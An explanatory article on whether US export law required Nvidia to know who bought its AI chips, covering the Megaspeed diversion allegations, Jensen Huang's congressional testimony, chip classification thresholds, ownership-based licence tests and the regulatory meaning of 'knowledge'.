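# Nvidia's duty under US export law to know who buys its chips

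## The dispute over what Nvidia had to know

Nvidia, a California company, designs the chips that run most of the world's large AI systems. Since 2022 the US government has required a licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China, but smugglers have moved some there anyway. In late 2026 a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, drew attention to one customer, Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US officials reportedly suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The scandal also brought before Congress and the public an older legal question about what a seller must have known, and how thoroughly it must have checked, when a customer passes restricted chips on to China.

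### What the chips do and who controls their export

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built them to draw video-game images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on millions of points at once. Training an AI model is similar work. A developer feeds the model huge quantities of text or images and repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its output improves. Running the finished model for users takes the same kind of arithmetic in smaller amounts at a time. The largest models need far more than one chip, so a server maker typically mounts eight in a machine, and a data centre wires many such machines together. The people who use the chips may be in a different country, because they can rent time on them over a network from a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips.

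Armed forces can use this computing power too, for example to analyse intelligence or design weapons. The US began its major restrictions in 2022 to limit Beijing's access to computing with possible military uses (Mollman, 2026, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China*). That August, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its two strongest chips to China, and in October it issued general rules. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that fell below the limits, and where to set those limits has been disputed ever since. The controls are a licensing system rather than a flat ban, so the government can approve sales.

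The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of commercial goods with military uses and sets the penalties for violations. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which predate ECRA. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the EAR, decides on licence applications and investigates violations, while the Justice Department brings any criminal case. BIS can also restrict sales to a single buyer. It can put an organisation on its Entity List, which means that nobody may send it controlled goods without a licence, or it can notify a seller in an "is informed" letter that it needs a licence to ship to a specific customer.

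The EAR apply to a controlled chip anywhere in the world. A company in Singapore that sends one on to China needs a licence, just as an exporter in California would. When a chip turns up in China, both the company that moved it there and the company that originally sold it may therefore be at fault, and the dispute over Nvidia is about the original seller.

### The scandal, October to December 2026

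In May 2025, well before the public had heard of Megaspeed, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, as Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. Nvidia says that it voluntarily stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed the next month, and that the government had neither put Megaspeed on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter about it.

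On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Jensen Huang had been the target of a Chinese spy plot and that Alice Huang, a Chinese executive with links to Megaspeed, had passed information to Beijing. The two Huangs are not related. *AI and spies* (2026), a timeline by the news agency AFP, says the newspaper also reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected Megaspeed of steering chips to China. According to Mollman, the alleged operation also aimed to get Nvidia to push for greater Chinese access to US technology. China's foreign ministry rejected the spying allegations as "entirely baseless vilification and smearing". No public evidence shows that Jensen Huang knew of any intelligence role or knowingly acted for China.

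On 8 November Nvidia's board announced an investigation, and on 12 November Huang resigned. Nvidia's announcement gave no reason. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia cited input from "senior levels of the United States government" and said it was confident that his return posed no national security risk. That is a judgement about Huang as chief executive and does not address whether past sales were lawful. The board continued its investigation, and Nvidia said government inquiries were also still open.

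The most specific allegation about exports came from The Information, a technology news site, which reported in November that Huang's relationship with Alice Huang had helped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reach China (Yildirim, 2026, *Nvidia Tries to Get Ahead of Jensen Huang’s Week From Hell*). Only some of those chips were subject to US export restrictions, according to the same account, so the figure would overstate any violation even if the report is entirely correct. By the end of November the government had blacklisted Megaspeed, and Commerce had finalised a new rule on AI exports.

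Congress then questioned Huang twice. On 1 December he spent more than 11 hours behind closed doors with the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on China. In his prepared statement, he said he believed Nvidia had complied with all the export control laws that applied to it. He was more careful about diversion, which means moving goods from the approved or declared buyer or place to a forbidden one. He said Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them, and that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge".

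Democrats and Republicans gave slightly different accounts of what Huang conceded. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China by diversion. The summary from the committee's Republican majority, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), states only that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. Either account is a change from 2025, when he said, not under oath, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

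According to the same summary, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made on it, or why the sales stopped. When the two Republican chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, published the transcript on 4 December, they accused him of "willful blindness". Their press release, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), counts 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". Those totals are weak evidence, since the questioning lasted 11 hours. The list of subjects he could not answer questions about is more useful. But Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers, so Huang's answers don't show what the people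 who did the checking knew.

The public hearing followed on 3 December, before the Senate Banking Committee. Huang told its chairman, Tim Scott, that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". His written testimony had also changed in two days. He had told the House that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed did not divert chips. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate: "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." The House statement was a hedged claim about what Megaspeed did, while the Senate statement covered only his own past belief. He then acknowledged recent press reports and promised to keep investigating. He also denied ever giving Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information, or believing she was a spy.

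An unnamed Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). That counts in Nvidia's favour, but it is one official's remark, made while inquiries were continuing. More testimony may come. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, and the Democrats, who take over both chambers in January, have promised further hearings (The Business Times, *Nvidia's Huang heads to Congress as spy scandal raises security questions*, 2026).

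Whether Alice Huang was a spy is a separate legal question from whether every sale to Megaspeed was legal, although the espionage story has drawn most of the public interest. The relationship matters to export law mainly if Nvidia learned something about its customer through it, or if it gave her influence over sales. Jim Himes, the Democrat who is about to chair the House Intelligence Committee, has said that his committee will ask whether she influenced which companies Nvidia sold to.

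### National Review and Huang's defenders

On 4 December, the day after the Senate hearing, the conservative magazine National Review published *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* (2026), a short piece by its senior political correspondent, Jim Geraghty. He argues that ECRA gave Commerce the authority to shape rules on "know your customer" checks and red flags. The checks cover who a buyer is and what it will do with the goods, and red flags are facts which suggest that goods may be headed for a forbidden user, use or country. Under those rules, he writes, companies must question potential customers, verify what they are told and stay out of deals that look suspicious, and they cannot "shrug" when their products are diverted.

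Geraghty was responding to unnamed readers of his newsletter that morning, whom he calls fans of Huang. He says they believe that neither Huang nor anyone else at Nvidia could have known that customers were reselling chips to hostile entities in China. If they are right, the customers who lied are to blame.

Nvidia and Huang have not gone as far as these defenders. The company says nobody in government formally told it to stop selling to Megaspeed, and Huang says Nvidia did not believe its customers were diverting chips. Both claims could be true, and Nvidia could still have had ways to find out whether chips were being diverted. It may even have had reasons to look. The request for Megaspeed's sales records in May 2025 was not a formal warning, but it showed Nvidia that investigators were interested.

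Gioino points out that Huang's defence is easier to make if Washington suspected Megaspeed from 2024 and never formally told Nvidia to stop. Scott has demanded that Commerce list every "is informed" letter BIS has sent since January 2025. The list should settle whether BIS formally warned Nvidia in that period, but not whether Nvidia needed a formal warning.

### Licence, knowledge and the chain of sale

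Geraghty and the people he answers are arguing about the claim that Nvidia had to know who was buying its chips, which combines several legal questions. To help separate them, suppose that a data-centre company in Singapore orders servers containing restricted Nvidia chips from a server maker in Taiwan, which bought the chips from Nvidia.

The first question, before what Nvidia knew, is whether the sale needed a licence. That depends on the date of the sale, how powerful the chip is, where it is going, and who the buyer is, including where its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) is located. If the parent has its headquarters in Beijing, the order can need a licence even if the servers never leave Singapore. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for shipments to countries including Singapore and Malaysia, but Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed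 in June 2025, so any direct sales before then fall under the older, looser rules.

Even if the buyer's owners really are Singaporean and no licence is needed on paper, the sale can be unlawful when the seller knows that the servers are going on to China. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and investigators can infer it from a deliberate avoidance of facts. The "willful blindness" the chairmen describe can therefore count as knowledge, and Huang's statement about what Nvidia "believed" may not be enough to show that the company lacked it. If the Singapore company has ordered far more servers than its building has the electricity to run, the legality of the sale depends largely on whether the seller had to notice that and whether it had to ask.

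The defenders' strongest argument is the length of the supply chain. In this example, the server maker dealt with the Singapore company, and Nvidia did not. Huang told the senators that chips were being diverted after computer manufacturers had built them into systems for data centres and cloud providers. When Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pressed him about companies that rent out computing power, including to users with possible links to China's military, Huang replied that identifying the users was hard "because obviously they're not my customers". He said that knowing one's end users, the people or companies that finally receive and use the goods, was a real problem "for the world, for us". His description of the business is fair, but it does not show that the duty to ask stops at the first buyer, and it does not apply to sales in which Nvidia dealt with the suspect company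 itself.

Renting adds another step between Nvidia and the user, since a Chinese developer can use chips in Singapore or Malaysia without anyone shipping them to China. Himes suspects Megaspeed offered this kind of access. "I bet we're going to find", he told CNN on 29 November, that it was selling training capacity on Nvidia's most advanced chips from Singapore. He was guessing, and his committee had not yet questioned Huang. If he is right, Megaspeed could have served Chinese customers without diverting any chips, and an inspector who counted the servers in its data centres would have found all of them there.

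## When a chip sale needs a licence

In most cases an exporter decides for itself whether a sale needs a licence. It looks up the product's classification under the EAR, then checks the destination country and the buyer. It applies to BIS only if these checks show that a licence is needed. Otherwise it ships the goods, and no licensing officer sees the sale beforehand. From November 2023 until after Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed, a seller could send even the strongest chips to an ordinary customer in Singapore without a licence, so whether a sale there needed a licence depended largely on who owned the customer.

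### Classifying the chip

The EAR contain a catalogue of controlled goods, the Commerce Control List, in which every entry has a code. Powerful AI chips come under 3A090. BIS simplified that entry in October 2023, and the thresholds are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. They use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

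TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform in theory. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models run mostly on this arithmetic. Data sheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. A seller can therefore multiply the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does a chip that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. If it has several processing units, the seller adds their scores.

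The speed in the advertisement is not always the right one to use. Nvidia lists the fastest version of the H100, a data-centre chip it announced in 2022, at about 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which half the numbers in a model are zeros in a set pattern and the chip skips them. The regulation uses the dense speed, at which the chip does every multiplication. For the H100 this is half the advertised figure, or about 989.5 trillion:

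TPP of the H100 = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,830

The dense 8-bit speed is twice as high and gives the same score.

The stricter of the two main categories, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800. The H100 scores more than three times that threshold. The older A100, at 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, scores 4,992 and barely meets it. Using the sparse speed by mistake would not change either chip's category, but a chip with a true score of 3,000 would seem to score 6,000 and wrongly appear to meet the threshold.

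A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also fall under 3A090.a if its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic circuits. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimetres of these circuits has a density of about 6.7, so it is in the category. Without this test, a company could get around the 4,800 limit by selling several small, dense chips instead of one large one.

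The other category, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips, with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, are outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800. Above that, the 2023 rule offered a licence exception. The seller notified BIS 25 days before shipping to China, and BIS told the seller whether it could use the exception. The H100 did not qualify for this exception because it is a data-centre chip in 3A090.a.

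Most buyers order servers rather than loose chips, and servers have their own entry, 4A090. A computer or circuit assembly falls under 4A090.a if any chip inside it meets the 3A090.a threshold, so a server with eight H100s is controlled as tightly as the H100s themselves. Some servers are classified primarily under another entry, for instance because they also encrypt data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) marks the ones that contain controlled chips with a ".z", as in 5A002.z. In June 2026, the BIS document *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the bureau's latest guidance on Chinese-owned buyers also applies to these servers.

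### Where the chip is going

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 lists those under a US arms embargo, such as China, which includes Hong Kong for export purposes. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. Groups D:1 and D:4 list countries that raise national-security or missile concerns.

The chip controls of October 2022 applied to China and, later, Macau. The 2023 rule extended them to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. From 17 November 2023, sending an H100 to any country covered by the controls required a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a presumption of denial to China, the rest of D:5 and Macau, meaning it would normally refuse. It presumed approval for the other countries, unless the buyer belonged to a company from D:5 or Macau. BIS's *Revision to License Review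 Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) later moved some applications for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This made approval more likely, but exporters still had to apply.

Singapore and Malaysia were not among the listed destinations. A seller who checked only the destination would have concluded that it could send any number of H100s to either country without a licence.

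### Who owns the buyer

A control based only on destination would let a Chinese company buy the chips through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. The 2023 rule closed this gap by requiring a licence for sales outside the listed countries if the chips were for a company based in Macau or a D:5 country, or one "whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" one of those places. BIS gave the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China with a data centre elsewhere.

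A sale to a Singapore buyer needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, for example if a Cayman Islands holding company owns the buyer and a Hangzhou company owns the holding company. If the ultimate parent is headquartered in Singapore, this test does not require a licence, even if the buyer has Chinese managers or rents its servers to Chinese customers. Those facts may still be red flags, and since November 2026 the renting may need a separate licence.

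BIS's guidance of May 2026 did not say whether a buyer can have more than one ultimate parent. Exporters asked this from the start, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which also notes that the guidance used both the singular and the plural. The answer matters for a joint venture that a Singaporean and a Chinese company own in equal shares. The test is also unclear when a person rather than a company owns the buyer. If a Chinese citizen owns a Singapore business directly, the business has no parent company, and on a plain reading the seller has to work out where the business itself has its headquarters, which a registered address in Singapore may not settle.

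A sale to Singapore could also need a licence because of an Entity List entry or an "is informed" letter, or because the seller knew that the chips were going on to China or to a forbidden use, such as a supercomputer there. If Nvidia is right that there was no listing or letter for Megaspeed, whether an H100 sale to the company in 2024 was legal depended on who owned it and what the seller knew about where the chips would go and how the buyer would use them.

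If two data-centre companies on the same street in Singapore placed identical orders in 2024, the seller could therefore ship to the Singaporean-owned one straight away, but needed a licence for the Chinese-owned one, which BIS would probably refuse. A Chinese-owned buyer thus had a strong reason to hide its parent company, and a seller that did not know who the parent was could not tell whether it needed a licence. To this extent, Geraghty is right that the buyer's identity mattered to the law. Whether the seller is at fault when a buyer lies about its parent is a harder question, which depends partly on which version of the rules was in force.

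### Singapore and Malaysia from 2023 to 2026

The rules for H100-class chips going to the two countries changed several times. In the table below, "Chinese-owned" means that the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The table covers only sales where the buyer is not on the Entity List, BIS has sent no letter, and the seller knows of no forbidden destination or use.

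| Date of sale | Other buyers | Chinese-owned buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | No licence | No licence on grounds of ownership |
| 17 November 2023 to 14 May 2025 | No licence | Licence |
| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Licence in the printed regulation, which BIS did not enforce | Licence, according to BIS, though some exporters may have believed otherwise until 31 May 2026 |
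| From 19 November 2026 | Licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US | Licence |

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send chips classified under 3A090.a anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer. It also introduced controls on the weights of some advanced AI models, which are the numbers a developer adjusts in training. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

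Companies never had to comply with the rule, because days before the deadline the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime the old text stayed on the books. On 8 June 2026 the eCFR's *Regional stability*, the relevant section in the government's online edition of its regulations, still required a licence for these chips "to or within any destination worldwide". Read literally, that covered every H100 sale to Singapore, although BIS had been telling exporters for a year that it would not enforce the requirement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had not sent Congress and the comptroller general the notifications that its non-enforcement policy required. In Baker McKenzie's view, this changed nothing for companies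 that were following the earlier rules.

The more serious problem concerned Chinese-owned buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the strongest chips from the section where BIS put it in 2023 into the new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, it was unclear whether the headquarters test still applied to those chips. The test for the weaker chips in 3A090.b had never moved, so it was unaffected. NTD's news report *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) describes this as a possible loophole through which Chinese AI companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia may have bought the most advanced chips for almost a year. Nobody has established how many chips they bought this way.

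The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the headquarters test still applied, because the test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and the promise not to enforce that rule did not cover it. This is a sensible account of what the government wanted, since it had never announced that Chinese subsidiaries were free to buy. But the guidance came a year late, and an exporter can fairly reply that BIS had promised not to enforce the provision that contained the test. Perhaps because it saw this difficulty, BIS allowed "bona fide operators of data centers" to keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice, if they otherwise followed the rules.

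The gap has a limited effect on the dispute over Megaspeed. Nvidia says it stopped supplying the company in June 2025, only weeks after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Sales between November 2023 and that announcement were subject to a headquarters test that nobody disputes.

However, moving the test to another part of the EAR may have changed what BIS has to prove. In 2023 BIS put the test in part 744, where licence requirements typically depend on what the seller knows about the end user or the end use. The AI Diffusion Rule moved it to part 742, where the requirement depends on the type of chip, its destination and, in this case, the buyer's headquarters. BIS relied on part 742 in its guidance. Hogan Lovells warned in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that BIS could now enforce the test on a strict liability basis,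 which means that it could penalise a seller who had no idea that the buyer's parent company was Chinese. Baker McKenzie's lawyers describe the position as in effect a return to the 2023 control on end users, in which case the seller's knowledge would still matter.

The disagreement could affect only Nvidia's last few months of sales to Megaspeed, from January to June 2025. Even for those sales, Hogan Lovells was writing about future enforcement. A case over sales in 2024 would have to use the 2023 version of the rules.

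### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS finally announced the replacement on 15 November 2026, in the middle of the scandal and three days after Huang's resignation. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means that it applies while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual because Commerce normally handles chip exports.

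The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens consequences, ranging from import restrictions to new licence requirements, for countries that tolerate evasion.

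The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, though the seller must then report on the sale. An American cloud company can therefore keep buying chips for its data centres in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian or European competitor there must wait for one. The seller already had to know whether the ultimate parent was Chinese, and since November 2026 it has also had to know whether the parent is American. Besides hiding a Chinese parent, a buyer may now have reason to falsely claim an American one.

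Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and restores the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which brings chips made abroad with US technology under the EAR. Nvidia's chips come largely from factories in Taiwan, so without such a provision many could move between foreign countries outside US control. Sellers have 30 days to complete shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect, under certain conditions. A separate part of the rule covers data centres in any country, whoever owns them, that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

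### The same order in 2024 and in December 2026

Suppose a data-centre company in Singapore orders 100 servers, each with eight H100s. The seller classifies the servers under 4A090.a or the equivalent ".z" entry. The buyer is not on the Entity List, and the seller has no sign that the servers will leave Singapore or that the buyer will rent them to Chinese companies.

In 2024, if the buyer's ultimate parent is Singaporean, the seller needs no licence, so it can ship all 800 chips without describing the buyer to BIS in a licence application. If the ultimate parent is in Shanghai, the seller needs a licence and BIS will presume denial. Shipping without one breaks the EAR even if nobody diverts a server.

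By December 2026 the seller also needs a licence for the order from the buyer with a Singaporean parent, because the servers are going to Singapore. The order from the buyer with a parent in Shanghai needs a licence because of both the destination and the parent. The seller could ship without a licence only if the buyer's ultimate parent were American, and it would then have to report the sale.

The change also lets officials check some buyers' claims about who owns them. In 2024 a company that hid its parent in Shanghai had to deceive only the seller, who then had no reason to apply for a licence. In December 2026, if such a company claims to be Singaporean, its false claim goes into a licence application to BIS. Officials there can compare the claim with intelligence and other companies' applications, which the seller has never seen.

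## What counts as knowledge, and whether a seller must ask

Suppose that in 2024 the buyer with the parent in Shanghai claims to be Singaporean, and the seller believes it and ships 800 H100s to Singapore without a licence. The buyer has lied, but the seller may have broken the EAR too. Some parts of the EAR prohibit an unlicensed export whatever the seller believed, while others apply only if the seller had "knowledge". The legal meaning of that word covers some sellers who would honestly say they did not know.

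### How the EAR define knowledge

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines knowledge to include positive knowledge that something "exists or is substantially certain to occur", which a seller has if the buyer emails that the servers are going on to Shenzhen. The definition also includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Compliance & Enforcement, a blog hosted by New York University, notes that the high-probability standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, uses the same concept. The blog predicts that export regulators will follow the bribery cases, where the government has relied on "high probability" for decades.

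Companies that divert chips rarely tell their suppliers, so a case about diversion will often depend on whether the seller was aware that diversion was highly probable. Suppose the seller has no email mentioning Shenzhen, but its engineers know that the buyer's building has only enough electricity for a tenth of the servers on order, and the buyer wants them delivered to a warehouse beside the airport. Neither fact proves diversion, but together they may make it very likely that most of the servers are going somewhere else. A seller that realises this has knowledge in the legal sense, even if it doesn't know where they are going.

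Investigators can't observe awareness directly, so the definition lets them infer it from "the conscious disregard of facts known to a person", as when a manager reads the engineers' note about the electricity and approves the shipment anyway. They can also infer it from "willful avoidance of facts", as when the manager cancels a site visit because the engineers might find the building half empty. Both examples involve a choice, and neither phrase obviously covers a manager who carelessly never thought about electricity at all.

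The EAR treat "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of "know" and define them all in terms of awareness. Investigators could still try to argue that a seller should have known, because lawyers often use "reason to know" for someone who should have worked something out, whether or not they did.

BIS proposed changing the definition of knowledge in 2004. *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* would have treated a party as knowing a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would have concluded that the fact was "more likely than not". The manager who never thought about electricity could have had knowledge under that test. BIS did not adopt it, and the definition still refers to a high probability.

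Nvidia could use this history in its defence, since BIS considered a reasonable-person test and left it out. The EAR contain a similar test elsewhere. Part 764, set out in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, requires anyone who has made a statement to BIS to correct it after receiving information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed. Nvidia's lawyers could argue that BIS wrote such a test into the rules where it wanted to penalise people for what they should have realised.

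In its 2004 proposal, BIS also wrote that replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" would not change its policy or practice, because companies already treated the two as the same. If BIS still thinks so, a seller like Nvidia that puts the chance of diversion at 55% has knowledge. A court might disagree, since "high" normally means more than slightly better than even, and the EAR give no percentage.

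### What a company knows

These examples assume that one person at the seller has all the facts. At a large company, a salesperson may know who really runs the customer, an engineer may know how much power its building has, and the compliance officer who approves the order may know neither. BIS once charged the company Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge of illegal exports. Export Law Blog points out in discussing the case that neither the definition of knowledge nor the section on violations explains when a company, as opposed to an employee, knows something.

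BIS warns in its "Know Your Customer" guidance that an employee's knowledge "can be imputed to a firm", which can make the firm liable for a violation. It tells companies to set up procedures that bring such knowledge to responsible senior officials, and adds that failing to do so "could be regarded as a form of self-blinding". The guidance doesn't settle whether investigators can combine facts that different employees held separately. But a company that keeps its engineers' information from its compliance officers can't count on the separation to protect it.

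Jensen Huang's ignorance therefore does little to clear Nvidia, because a salesperson or compliance officer may have known more than he did. But if he learned from Alice Huang that Megaspeed was sending chips to China, investigators could attribute that knowledge to Nvidia even if he never told the compliance team. No public evidence shows that he learned this.

The law firm GW Thompson Law discusses a case in which an exporter had received a tip-off, but BIS's charging letter did not address whether the recipient had read it. The firm doubts that such a message alone establishes that the exporter "knew". The Commerce Department's May 2025 request for Megaspeed's sales records certainly reached Nvidia, but it was not an allegation of diversion. The request probably didn't give Nvidia knowledge by itself, but it was a good reason to look harder at any order still waiting to ship.

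### Going ahead despite a violation

The tenth general prohibition in the EAR forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, transport or "otherwise service" an item with knowledge that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with it. Section 764.2(e) makes this a violation in similar terms.

A seller that needed no licence to sell H100s to a Singaporean-owned buyer in 2024 could still break the law. If it knew that the buyer planned to send the chips on to Shenzhen without a licence, it broke section 764.2(e) by selling, because the buyer's plan was an intended violation. The provision also covers companies other than the exporter, such as a bank that finances the order or a chip designer that supplies the server maker, if they have the necessary knowledge.

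A seller that learns of a diversion after an innocent sale did not violate section 764.2(e) by making the sale, but it can violate that section by then repairing the diverted servers. If Nvidia's continuing investigation of Megaspeed finds that particular servers went to China unlawfully, Nvidia will have to stop supporting them unless BIS permits the support.

BIS has sometimes read a duty to investigate into the tenth prohibition. According to the law firm Davis Polk, BIS's guidance for financial institutions interprets "knowledge" so broadly that banks have an affirmative duty to investigate and screen for possible violations. The guidance is an agency's reading of its own rule, addressed to banks, and a court might not accept it. But it suggests how BIS might argue against a chip seller, which usually knows far more about an order than the bank does.

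### When a seller has to ask

Geraghty bases his argument on BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, which the EAR include as Supplement No. 3 to part 732. BIS amended part 732 again in November 2026, but Nvidia says it had stopped supplying Megaspeed long before then. In the version current in January 2026, BIS tells a seller to begin by looking for red flags in the information it receives. If there are none, BIS says the seller can rely on the customer's statements and has "no affirmative duty" to question or check them, unless another part of the EAR expressly requires it.

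If there is a red flag, however, the seller has "a duty to check out the suspicious circumstances". It must ask about the end use, the end user or the final country, and then reassess all the information. It can proceed if the answers explain the red flag. BIS warns that if they don't and the seller ships anyway, it runs the risk of having had "knowledge". A seller that still has concerns should drop the sale or give BIS all the relevant information, for example in a licence application, and wait.

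BIS also tells companies not to "self-blind" to red flags by cutting off information that would reach them in the normal course of business. Its example is a company that instructs its sales force to tell customers not to discuss where the product is really going. Such a policy would not protect the company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor.

A seller does not self-blind merely by accepting an ordinary order without a questionnaire, but it probably does if it drops its usual questionnaire for a single valuable customer because it is worried about the answers. Investigators would need to know the seller's normal practice to tell these cases apart.

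The legal status of the guidance is odd. BIS prints it in the Code of Federal Regulations alongside the binding rules and uses the word "duty", but also writes, "This guidance does not change or interpret the EAR." The 2004 proposal would have deleted that sentence, but it remains. So the guidance probably doesn't make failing to ask an offence. If a seller ignores a red flag and the buyer turns out to be legitimate, it is hard to see what violation BIS could charge. But if the servers go to China, the ignored red flag becomes evidence that the seller consciously disregarded what it knew.

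### A seller who is wrong about the parent company

Civil liability for an unlicensed export generally does not require proof of knowledge. Section 764.2(a) forbids any transaction "prohibited by or contrary to" the EAR, regardless of the seller's state of mind. If a clerk mistakes an H100 for a gaming chip and ships it to Hong Kong without a licence, the company has committed a violation. But criminal liability under section 764.3(b) requires that the person acted "willfully", which is harder to prove than knowledge.

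A seller who misjudges a buyer's ultimate parent is not necessarily liable in a civil case. Section 764.2(a) penalises the breach of some other rule, and that rule may itself depend on knowledge. If a licence is required only when the seller knows that the parent is Chinese, a seller who didn't know did not need a licence for the export.

In 2024, when the headquarters test was still in part 744, a seller who checked the buyer's ownership and received convincing forged documents would probably have had a good defence. If the seller strongly suspected that the buyer's parent company was in Shanghai, it would probably have needed a licence, and shipping without one would have been a violation.

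For sales between January and June 2025, the answer depends on the disputed effect of moving the test to part 742. If Hogan Lovells are right that BIS can now enforce the test through strict liability, and if BIS could apply that reading to past sales, even the seller with the forged documents would be liable. If the test is still an end-user control, that seller would not be liable.

Since 19 November 2026, a seller has had less room for honest mistakes about a buyer in Singapore. On a plain reading, the exclusion for American-owned buyers depends on where the headquarters actually is, so a seller who relies on a false claim of American ownership has made an unlicensed export. The separate licence for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies depends on what the seller knows, and Morrison Foerster explain that it applies when the seller has knowledge "at the time of the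 transaction" that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to such companies.

The rule that brings foreign-made chips under the EAR also requires knowledge, but that requirement has become almost a formality. The text of BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* requires only knowledge that the chip is "destined to any location worldwide", which anyone who ships a chip has.

### National Review's claim

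Geraghty's central claim is that companies are "required to perform due diligence on potential customers", and he cites BIS's guidance for this. He is right that companies must stay out of suspicious deals, since a seller that can't explain a red flag should not go ahead.

He mistakenly applies to every sale a duty that sellers have only when something looks wrong. In the guidance he links to, BIS tells exporters that they have no affirmative duty to "inquire" or "verify" when a sale raises no red flags.

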